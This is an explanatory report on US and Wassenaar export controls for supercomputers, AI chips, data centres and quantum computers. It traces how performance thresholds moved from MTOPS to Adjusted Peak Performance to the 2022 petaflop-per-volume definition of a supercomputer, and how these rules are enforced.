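# Export restrictions on supercomputers and quantum computers, and how they interact with AI hardware policy

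## What do these rules control, and how is computing power counted?

Export controls on computers are laws that require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain machines, parts, software or technical knowledge abroad. By 2026 they covered supercomputers, which use thousands of processors together on one large calculation; the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the data centres that house them; and quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits. Each rule needs a threshold above which a licence is required. Regulators measure ordinary hardware by its arithmetic speed and quantum hardware by its number of qubits and their error rates, and many of the difficulties in this field come from what those measures leave out.

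According to a June 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, export controls apply to military goods and to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that can also help someone make weapons. Export controls traditionally cover every recipient, whereas sanctions target one country or buyer to change its behaviour. The American rules on computing do not fit neatly into either category, since many of them apply only to China and the other arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR.

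### Why governments restrict powerful computers

BIS (2022) justified the October 2022 rule, which created control list entries for advanced AI chips, by saying that China was using such chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to track its own citizens with AI surveillance. BIS also cited its 2015 restrictions on exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors and boards. US officials described those machines as "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a claim that outsiders cannot easily check.

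Codebreaking is the main worry about quantum computers. A large enough one could break the public-key encryption that protects military messages and bank transfers, as National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) explains. No such machine exists yet, but adversaries already collect encrypted data hoping to read it later, so data that must stay secret for decades is at risk today.

According to SIPRI, the US government also aims to keep the American lead in technology, which affects how high the limits can be. A limit meant to hinder nuclear weapons design can be high enough to cover only a few exceptional machines, but one meant to preserve a general lead in AI has to cover the chips that ordinary companies buy in bulk.

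### The legal tools

The simplest tool is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and describes an item by its technical features. Entry 3A090 covers high-performance chips, 4A090 the computers that contain them, and 4A906 quantum computers. An exporter checks the product against the entry and then checks the destination, because the same entry can require a licence for one country and not for another. The October 2022 rule required a licence for 3A090 chips bound for China and for a few states under older anti-terrorism controls. The quantum entries that BIS added in September 2024 require a licence for almost every country, including Canada and the United Kingdom, although BIS exempts countries that adopt adequate controls of their own.

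A list of controlled items cannot cover ordinary parts that end up in supercomputers, so BIS also uses end-use controls, which depend on what the exporter knows about the item's purpose. Section 744.23 of the EAR, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, matters most for supercomputers. For example, a company can normally ship a chip in entry 3A991, which carries only anti-terrorism controls, to China without a licence. If the company knows that the chip will go into a Chinese supercomputer or help to repair one, it needs a licence, and none of the usual exceptions applies. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot avoid the rule by ignoring signs of the chip's likely use. BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence. When it wrote the rule in 2022,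 BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new chip entries and only five from section 744.23, presumably because few sellers would knowingly supply a Chinese supercomputer and expect approval.

In November 2026 BIS added an end-use control for data centres, section 744.24. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides access to more than 12,000,000 units of computing capacity to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned by a parent based there. If a data centre that already has the chips later takes on such a customer, its operator must get authorisation.

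The Entity List names organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved in, or are at significant risk of joining, activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The list includes China's national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Tianjin and Wuxi. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence received a $95 million penalty for breaches, after admitting that staff at its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to entities that develop supercomputers for China's military.

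The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to some goods made abroad. Without it, they would reach only goods that leave the United States, or American goods that change hands abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US law if specified American technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. The exporter then works out whether that item, destination, use and buyer require a licence. BIS defended this reach in 2022 on the grounds that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts using American technology, so a rule covering only American shipments would miss them. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million under the rule for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei and its affiliates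 without a licence.

When an export needs a licence, the review policy determines how officials approach the application. Under a presumption of approval they expect to grant it, under a presumption of denial they expect to refuse it, and under case-by-case review they presume neither. Section 744.23, as it stood in February 2025, used all three. Applications for China generally faced a presumption of denial, but a buyer headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries had a presumption of approval, so long as no company from a D:5 country held a majority of it. The review policy can change without any change to the technical limit. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 still needed a licence,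 but its chance of reaching a Chinese customer had improved considerably.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's export controls do little if a buyer can get the same machine from another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States and Russia but not China, exists partly to prevent this. It began work in 1996, after the Western allies dissolved COCOM, their Cold War export-control body, in 1994. Its members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, including computers. According to Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, each state applies the lists through its own law and decides alone whether to license a sale. The European Union bases its shared dual-use list on those of Wassenaar and the other export-control groups. Additions to the Wassenaar lists need consensus, which has given Russia a veto, and since 2022 members have adopted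 several controls on semiconductors and quantum computers nationally instead.

### Precision and peak speed

Computers doing scientific or AI work mostly handle floating-point numbers, which store a value as digits and an exponent, much as scientific notation does. Adding or multiplying two of them is one floating-point operation. A teraflop is a trillion such operations per second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

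These units mean little unless the precision, the number of bits each value occupies, is also given. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven, while an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values. Simulations of explosions or airflow run through millions of steps, and small rounding errors can build up along the way, so they often need 64 bits. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

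Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, shows how far the speeds diverge. NVIDIA gives the standard server version a peak of 34 teraflops at 64 bits, or 67 on the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. At 32 bits the ordinary figure is 67. At 8 bits it is 3,958, but with an asterisk. University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the starred speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips values that are zero, and that the speed without it is half, or about 1,979 teraflops. Now put a thousand of these chips in a room:

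- at 64 bits, on tensor cores: 1,000 × 67 teraflops = 67 petaflops
- at 32 bits: 1,000 × 67 teraflops = 67 petaflops
- at 8 bits: 1,000 × 1,979 teraflops = 1,979 petaflops

The same room is thirty times as powerful at 8 bits as at 64, and nobody has moved a cable.

The gap has become much wider in some newer chips. Nvidia sells its B200 and B300 chips on boards of eight. Both boards reach 600 teraflops at 32 bits and, without sparsity, 36 petaflops at 8 bits. But at 64 bits, the B200 board reaches 296 teraflops and the later B300 board only 10, according to Nvidia. A regulator counting 64-bit operations would conclude that the newer board was about 97% weaker, although it is at least as good for AI work. The preliminary specification for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, lists two 64-bit figures: 33 teraflops from the hardware itself and 200 from software that emulates 64-bit arithmetic on the tensor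 cores. Which of these a regulator should treat as the chip's peak is not obvious.

Peak is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every tick of the clock, and anyone can compute it from a data sheet. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the world ranking since June 2026, has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second. The TOP500 (2026) list gives its peak as 2,735.82 petaflops at 64 bits, which implies that each core can complete 128 operations per tick.

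Real programs run below a computer's peak speed because processors wait for data. On Linpack, a test that solves a huge system of equations and suits supercomputers well, LineShine sustained 2,198.40 petaflops, about 80% of its peak. On a harder test that depends more on moving data through memory, TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 22 petaflops, less than 1% of its peak but still the best score in the world. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine came only fourth on a test that mixes in lower-precision arithmetic, because it has no dedicated low-precision accelerators.

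US rules use the theoretical peak, which an exporter can calculate before shipping anything and which software does not affect. But two machines with equal peaks may differ greatly in what they can do. US law sets its 64-bit limit for a supercomputer at 100 petaflops of peak speed within a fixed volume. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) counted 27 machines that sustained at least 100 petaflops in the November 2026 ranking.

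### Qubits and errors

A quantum computer has no comparable speed rating, so regulators consider how many quantum bits, or qubits, it has and how well they work. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can hold a weighted combination of both until someone measures it. A group of qubits can hold combinations of all their joint values, which certain algorithms use to reach an answer in far fewer steps. These algorithms require qubits to interact. The standard two-qubit operation, the C-NOT, flips one qubit if the other is 1. Every such operation has some chance of error, and the chances compound. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and independent errors, a program of 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without a fault (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). At one in 10,000, the chance is about 90%. A machine with many poor qubits may therefore be less useful than one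 with fewer good ones. Engineers can also combine many physical qubits, the hardware units, into one more reliable logical qubit, so a qubit count needs to specify which kind is being counted.

### What the numbers stand in for

| What the rules measure | Unit | What the number stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| A whole machine | Peak petaflops at 64 or 32 bits within a fixed volume | Ability to run large simulations, such as those for weapons design |
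| A chip | Total Processing Performance (TPP): peak speed multiplied by bit length; also TPP per square millimetre of chip | Usefulness for training and running AI |
| Capacity supplied by a data centre | TPP added up across the chips a customer can use | How much AI work a customer can do on hardware it does not own |
| A quantum processor | Number of qubits, together with the C-NOT error rate | Progress towards a machine that could break codes or outrun ordinary computers |

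All four measures describe what hardware could do at its best, but designing a missile or training a surveillance system also takes software, data and skilled staff. The data-centre measure is the furthest from the traditional idea of an export because no goods travel to the customer. For that reason, BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) points out that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed new legislation, before it issued the November 2026 rule under existing law.

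## How did earlier limits on computer speed cope with faster machines?

Officials coped mainly by raising the limits. *Export Controls* (2002), one of a series of reviews by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted seven changes to the American limit between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised it almost a thousandfold. In 2006 the government changed the unit of measurement, and the new limit has since risen about ninetyfold. Officials based most of these decisions on what computer makers were about to sell. They did much less to study what China or Russia could do with the faster machines, and GAO complained about that for years.

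### Counting theoretical operations

The Commerce Department began to measure computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The quantity behind the unit was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). To calculate it, an exporter took the highest rate at which each processor could do arithmetic and multiplied it by a factor, L, for word length, meaning precision in bits:

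L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Other rules set out how to combine the scores of several processors. The result was a theoretical maximum, like the peak petaflops in today's rules. Intel's 386, a personal-computer chip of the 1980s, scored about 6 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four "computer tiers". Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and two limits: 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for buyers with military or weapons-proliferation links. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could get almost nothing.

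Under the double limit for tier 3, sellers had to decide whether a buyer was civilian. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that some officials and companies thought sellers lacked the information to tell, particularly in China. Commerce approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year but only 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, exporters sent 77 such machines to China without individual licences. Another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 breaches of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

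Congress had already reacted in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every such machine after delivery. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be but learned little about what it was calculating. China at first refused these visits and later dictated their timing. By 2002, the backlog of checks there exceeded 700.

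The same act slowed later increases in the limits. Before raising a limit for tier 3, the President had to send Congress a report on the availability of comparable machines from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. A new notification level could take effect only 180 days after the report, so the level announced on 30 August 2000 did not apply until 26 February 2001, although the matching licence limit changed at once. By 2006 the licence limit also had a 60-day waiting period (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). Moving a country out of tier 3 took 120 days, so Bulgaria, by then a NATO member, had to wait until June 2006.

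| When | Limit for tier 3 countries |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS for most exports (the tiers did not yet exist) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, after an earlier rise announced in July 1999 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

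The limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, doubling about every fifteen months. The August 2000 increase shows how officials chose these limits. The fastest mass-market chip then scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS chip by the autumn and eight-processor servers rated at 26,000 MTOPS in early 2001. The administration reasoned that it could not control goods that companies would make by the tens of thousands each month, so it set the limit just above their ratings.

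This method relied on industry forecasts, and the one used in 2002 was wrong. The White House justified the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS by saying that servers with 32 Itanium processors, a new Intel design, would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Several of the others had no plans to, because of a lack of software and customers. An industry coalition had asked for the change, and Commerce did no formal study of its own because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. The existing limit also blocked few exports. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one, including six for China.

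The new limit lifted restrictions on computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, which met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The United States had also acted alone. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which gave American companies an advantage over competitors in allied countries. State Department officials feared that the move would make later agreements harder to reach.

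### Controllability and foreign availability

The 1996 limits drew heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart judged computers by controllability, meaning how difficult a machine was to track compared with what government and industry were willing to pay to track it. Their six factors were the machine's power, physical size, entry-level price, ease of upgrading, number of units sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through resellers. Small servers that dealers sell by the thousand are harder to track than a few room-sized machines that the maker's own engineers install.

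Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that a computer became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, partly because makers lost track of machines that customers had replaced. They therefore judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and expected the same of 7,000 MTOPS machines by 1997. They thought enforcing a lower limit would cost too much, damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry for little benefit.

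GAO criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that these machines were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. Its estimates of how many units would be too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, but it did not because the US government had not collected the information. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on described machines below 4,000 MTOPS as uncontrollable.

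GAO preferred the older test of foreign availability. As GAO explained it, goods met this test under the Export Administration Act of 1979 if the target country could get them without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, making American controls ineffective. By that standard, the 1998 controls seemed fairly effective. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Of three Japanese competitors, two reported no sales to tier 3, and a German company had made a few. Japan and Germany had controls similar to the American ones, and Japan had coordinated its controls with the United States since 1984. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but American officials could confirm only about 2,500. India had reached about 2,000, and an Energy Department official believed that Russia had never passed that level.

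Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept". It argued that in a global market, what mattered was whether a machine was available anywhere, including from American companies and their resellers. GAO pointed out that Commerce's own annual report that year had called setting limits above foreign availability the key to effective controls. Foreign availability concerns whether a buyer can go to a foreign supplier, while controllability concerns whether a government can keep track of its own country's products. An American computer can therefore be uncontrollable even when no foreign company makes anything like it. GAO had much better evidence on foreign suppliers. The claim about leakage was plausible, but the agencies could not show GAO any case of a country secretly upgrading an American machine past the limit.

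The Energy Department did not conclude until June 1998, two and a half years after the limits were raised, that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on test explosions. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their own tests that May. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much, and a country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. The danger of a machine therefore depended largely on its owner's test data, which no speed limit could reflect.

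A follow-up study in 1998 by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. When President Clinton raised the limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, his report to Congress covered only 22 applications and did not discuss how China's or Russia's use of any of them would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) had already found that the report on the 1999 increase did not fully meet the law's requirements.

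### Clusters of ordinary processors

All of these limits applied to individual machines. By the late 1990s engineers could match the performance of a much larger system by networking many ordinary computers and dividing a calculation among them. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed this in February 2000. The limit in August 2000 was 28,000 MTOPS, and none of the parts in a cluster needed a licence.

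Clusters were also cheap. Livermore estimated that connecting the computers added 10 to 30% to their price, and much of the software was free. The resulting cluster performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, by Livermore's estimate. One Indian computing centre on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. Livermore warned that controlling single machines while ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO agreed and called the whole system of controls ineffective.

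MTOPS could not rate a cluster properly, because multiplying one computer's score by the number of computers ignored the time spent handing out tasks and exchanging results. It was also flawed for single machines, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out memory and internal connections. Officials, companies and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. They still thought MTOPS adequate for a single processor but wanted a review every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts regarded it as obsolete.

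Clusters could not handle every task, because some calculations do not divide into pieces that run side by side, and some battlefield uses need answers too quickly. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that building a cluster was easier than running one, since without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine. GAO used these points to argue against raising the limit in 2002, saying that unrestricted sales would give countries computers they had struggled to build for themselves. The State Department defended the increase by saying that clusters had made control impossible, which was close to GAO's own argument in 2000. That argument seems right for work that divides easily. A limit on single machines could still hinder someone doing other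 kinds of work, but nobody had published a list of the military problems this included.

It was hard to find a better measure. Experts had trouble agreeing on what a processor was, which complicated any limit based on counting them. The Linpack benchmark gave different scores under different operating systems, and some manufacturers warned that designers would build machines to get around any benchmark the government chose. Defense Department officials considered measuring how fast data moved between processor and memory, which would have singled out traditional supercomputers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every alternative either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

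### The change to Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement came from a 2004 assessment by the Defense and Energy Departments. Wassenaar's members adopted it in December 2005, and it took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only floating-point additions and multiplications at 64 bits or more, which is double precision, and weights them by the type of processor:

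APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

Here R is the peak double-precision speed of each processor in teraflops, and W is its weight, which is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, as the classic supercomputers from Cray and NEC did. BIS gave such machines a higher weight because they performed better on some important applications. It called 0.3 a rough approximation of how other machines compared with them over a range of programs.

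Take a computer from that period with 200 processors, each running at 2 billion cycles per second and completing four double-precision operations per cycle:

- speed of one processor: 2 billion × 4 = 8 billion operations per second, or 0.008 teraflops
- speed of the whole machine: 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 teraflops
- APP with ordinary processors: 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 WT
- APP with vector processors: 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 WT

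The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a seller could ship the ordinary machine to China without a licence unless there were concerns about its end use. The vector machine needed a licence, even though its peak speed was the same. Without the weighting, the limit was 2.5 teraflops for ordinary processors and about 0.83 teraflops for vector processors.

BIS chose double precision largely to correct a distortion in the old formula. Cheap personal-computer chips had gained sound and video instructions that performed several short operations at once. Under CTP, a chip that could do four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation scored 4 × ½, or twice as much, even though it was no better at simulating an explosion. BIS said that counting short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. Leaving them out made sense in 2006, when the worry was weapons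 design and the fast machines were scientific ones. APP still does not count short operations, although they later became the main work of AI chips.

The change also largely gave up on restricting clusters, since the notes to the formula add up processors that share memory and leave out those connected only through a network. BIS acknowledged that Chinese clusters of commodity processors were already among the world's 500 fastest computers and said that the 0.75 WT limit took account of this. It now aimed to control the specialised machines that few companies could make. It expected licence applications for high-performance computers to fall by six, or about 90%, over the next six months. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer, by contrast, can include clusters because it counts all the computing capacity within a fixed volume.

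### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

APP was a better measure than MTOPS for its purpose, but the limit still had to rise. Wassenaar's members agreed on the first increase in December 2009, the President reported to Congress in February 2011, and the rule appeared that June, eighteen months after the agreement (Bureau of Industry and Security summary, reproduced in Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, 2011). The limit rose to 3 WT in 2012 and rose again in 2014 and 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014; Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). By the beginning of 2023, the limit in entry 4A003 was 29 WT.

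The latest increase raised the limit to 70 WT on 14 March 2023, 60 days after the Commerce Secretary reported to Congress and fifteen months after Wassenaar's members had agreed on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) that servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the previous limit of 29 WT and would probably pass it with the next generation of chips. Banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted such servers for their databases. Members expected 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. The limit had risen from 0.75 to 70 WT in seventeen years, doubling about every two years and seven months, half as fast as in the MTOPS years.

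American law still uses APP, but the measure has lost importance. Exporters must state the APP of a controlled computer when they apply for a licence, according to the regulations as they appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes them. In 2006, Wassenaar's list of especially sensitive items included technology for developing or producing computers above 0.1 WT. The American version of that list, in CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774*, now has only one entry for computers, 4A001.a.2, which covers radiation-hardened machines regardless of speed.

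The database servers that Wassenaar's members had in mind run mainly on general-purpose processors. AI servers usually contain eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia's double-precision figures for three generations of these boards give the following results, using the 0.3 weight:

| Eight-GPU board | Peak at 64 bits | APP | Compared with 70 WT |
|---|---|---|---|
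| H100 | 8 × 67 = 536 teraflops | 160.8 WT | More than twice the limit |
| B200 | 296 teraflops | 88.8 WT | Over the limit |
| B300 | 10 teraflops | 3 WT | About 4% of the limit |

The calculation assumes that the eight chips share memory in the sense the formula requires, and it leaves out the server's ordinary processors, which would add little. Treating the GPUs as vector processors would triple the scores, but the B300 board would still reach only 9 WT. The H100 came out before the 70 WT limit was set, so a server with eight of them was well over the limit from the start.

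The newest of the three boards is therefore the only one below the limit, although it is no weaker for AI work. A B300 server still needs a licence for China, but under the separate entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them. Its successor may exceed the limit again. On Nvidia's preliminary figures, eight Rubin chips would score about 79 WT from their double-precision hardware alone, and 480 WT if a regulator counted the emulated speed instead.

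## When does US law call a machine a supercomputer?

In US export law, a supercomputer is a computing system with a theoretical peak performance of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. BIS wrote this definition for an end-use control on Chinese supercomputers that took effect on 21 October 2022. Meeting the definition changes the treatment of a machine's parts but does not put the machine itself on the control list.

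### A speed within a space

A machine needs to reach only one of the two speeds. Many processors are about twice as fast in single precision (32-bit) as in double precision (64-bit), which is probably why BIS set the single-precision limit twice as high. A machine built from such processors reaches both limits at about the same size. One built from chips with little double-precision hardware, such as Nvidia's B300, reaches the single-precision limit first, so that limit matters most for AI clusters.

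The definition refers to a "collective maximum theoretical" speed, so an exporter adds up the peak speeds of all the processors in the system. If a chip has two peak speeds at the same precision, as the H100 does at 64 bits, the word "maximum" suggests using the higher one. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a "system" broadly, as any combination of equipment, parts, firmware or software that operate together to perform a function.

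BIS calls the 41,600 cubic feet an envelope and explains it with an example of racks, the cabinets that hold servers. Each rack is 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high:

- volume of one rack: 4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet
- racks in the envelope: 41,600 ÷ 104 = 400
- floor space: 400 × 16 = 6,400 square feet, or a square with sides of 80 feet

If those 400 racks shared 100 petaflops equally, each would have a quarter of a petaflop. In practice, racks need gaps between them so that technicians can reach them and air can flow. Under a note to the definition, the envelope may include the empty floor between racks, and adjacent floors if the machine spans more than one. If aisles took up half the floor, the envelope would hold only 200 racks, and they would need to average half a petaflop each.

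The definition therefore depends on how tightly the machine is packed as well as how fast it is. If a 150-petaflop machine fills 83,200 cubic feet evenly, any one envelope contains only 75 petaflops, so the machine is not legally a supercomputer. The same hardware in half the space would be one. This assumes that a machine qualifies when any 41,600 cubic feet of it contain enough computing capacity. The text could also mean that the whole machine must fit inside the envelope, but that would exclude the largest supercomputers, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. The space limit makes little difference for the fastest machines. LineShine, with its peak of about 2,736 petaflops, would still qualify if its processors filled 27 envelopes evenly, or about 173,000 square feet of floor.

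The notes leave some practical questions open. BIS multiplied the floor area by the height of a rack. Counting all the space up to a 13-foot ceiling would halve the permitted area to 3,200 square feet. The envelope "may" include empty floor, but it is unclear whether an exporter must include it, or whether cooling equipment counts towards the volume. The notes cover adjacent floors but not adjacent buildings. These details affect only machines near the limit, but a foreign supplier may have to guess about those, because it will seldom have the floor plan of a Chinese computing centre.

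A further note describes a typical supercomputer as a multi-rack system with thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores, high power demand and a need for cooling. Its memory may be shared or, as in a cluster, distributed. One commenter asked whether "closely coupled" meant that all the hardware and software had to depend on one another, and whether the type of connection mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the note described typical machines and added no requirement. It said the term referred to cores that work in parallel at one location over a fast connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, which excludes computers linked over long distances by the internet.

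Ethernet is also the standard wiring in offices and data centres, so this reply excludes very little equipment in a single room. It also does not settle whether servers "operate together", and so form one system, if they share a hall and a network but work on separate jobs for separate customers.

### From named organisations to any large machine

Before 2022, BIS restricted Chinese supercomputing mainly by naming organisations on the Entity List. In February 2015 it added the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, which housed the university's TianHe machines, because of suspected nuclear weapons work. In June 2019 it added five more organisations for their part in exascale computing and their military ties. They were the supercomputer maker Sugon, three chip companies that use the name Haiguang, and the Wuxi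 Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology.

BIS added seven more organisations to the list in April 2021: the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium. It said that computing facilities like theirs had helped to design stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles.

The Entity List names specific organisations, so it cannot cover a new centre or a company that officials have not yet noticed. The 2022 end-use control applies to any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. But the Entity List is stricter in that a company needs a licence to send even one server to the Tianjin centre, whatever the size of the machine the server will join.

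### Which sales need a licence

Whether section 744.23 requires a licence depends on what the item is, how it will be used and what the seller knows. In the 2022 text, the supercomputer control covers chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components from eight control list entries. Some of these entries, such as 3A001, already required a licence for China, while others, such as 3A991, 4A994 and 5A992, cover much more ordinary goods. The control doesn't cover items outside these entries, such as a plain metal rack, but the part of the section on advanced chip factories covers any item subject to the EAR.

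One commenter warned that even a standard laptop could need a licence if someone used it in a supercomputer. The commenter also thought the 100-petaflop limit was easy to reach and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to identify the machines it was actually concerned about. BIS replied that the definition already contained clear technical parameters, which did not address the commenter's complaint that it covered too much.

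The control covers developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing a supercomputer. The EAR's general definition of "use" joins the last six of these activities with "and", so a rule that mentioned only "use" might have applied only when all six were present. BIS listed the activities separately and joined them with "or", making clear that any one is enough. The control also covers parts that go into other parts, and BIS gave the example of a chip that goes into a server, which then goes into a supercomputer. The chip's maker may need a licence even if it never deals with the supercomputer's owner.

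Other replies were less clear about what the control covers. When a company asked about network equipment that serves a supercomputer manufacturer's offices, BIS agreed that such equipment was outside the control if it played no part in the listed activities, but told exporters to analyse the connection themselves. It also confirmed that merely reselling a supercomputer is not a listed activity, although selling one knowing that someone has broken the rule, or is about to, can be a separate offence.

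BIS contradicted itself in its reply about data storage. A commenter had asked it to confirm that a self-contained storage unit, in its own enclosure, was not a "component" under the rule. BIS wrote that it did not consider such units controlled, because they are neither computers nor parts of computers, but in the next sentence it wrote that storage units in entry 5A002 do count as components. An exporter of storage equipment would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

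The seller must know about the supercomputer when it ships the item, for example because the order mentions one. How hard it must look for such signs is a matter of judgement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) lists four things to review when dealing with Chinese chip factories: public information, the capability of the item, proprietary market data, and the buyer's statements about end use. BIS later confirmed that the same standard applied to section 744.23. It encouraged companies to collect buyers' statements but did not expect one from every computer user in China.

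If the control applies, the exporter cannot use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to ship certain goods without an individual licence. For example, an exporter can ordinarily send some 3A001 replacement parts to China under the exception for servicing and repair, but not if they are for a supercomputer. A commenter asked BIS to allow this exception for equipment that had reached China lawfully before October 2022. BIS refused because machines depend on spare parts to keep running, and it no longer supported the use of these items in China. In effect, it wanted existing supercomputers to become harder to maintain. BIS also defended introducing the 2022 rules quickly, saying a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future machines.

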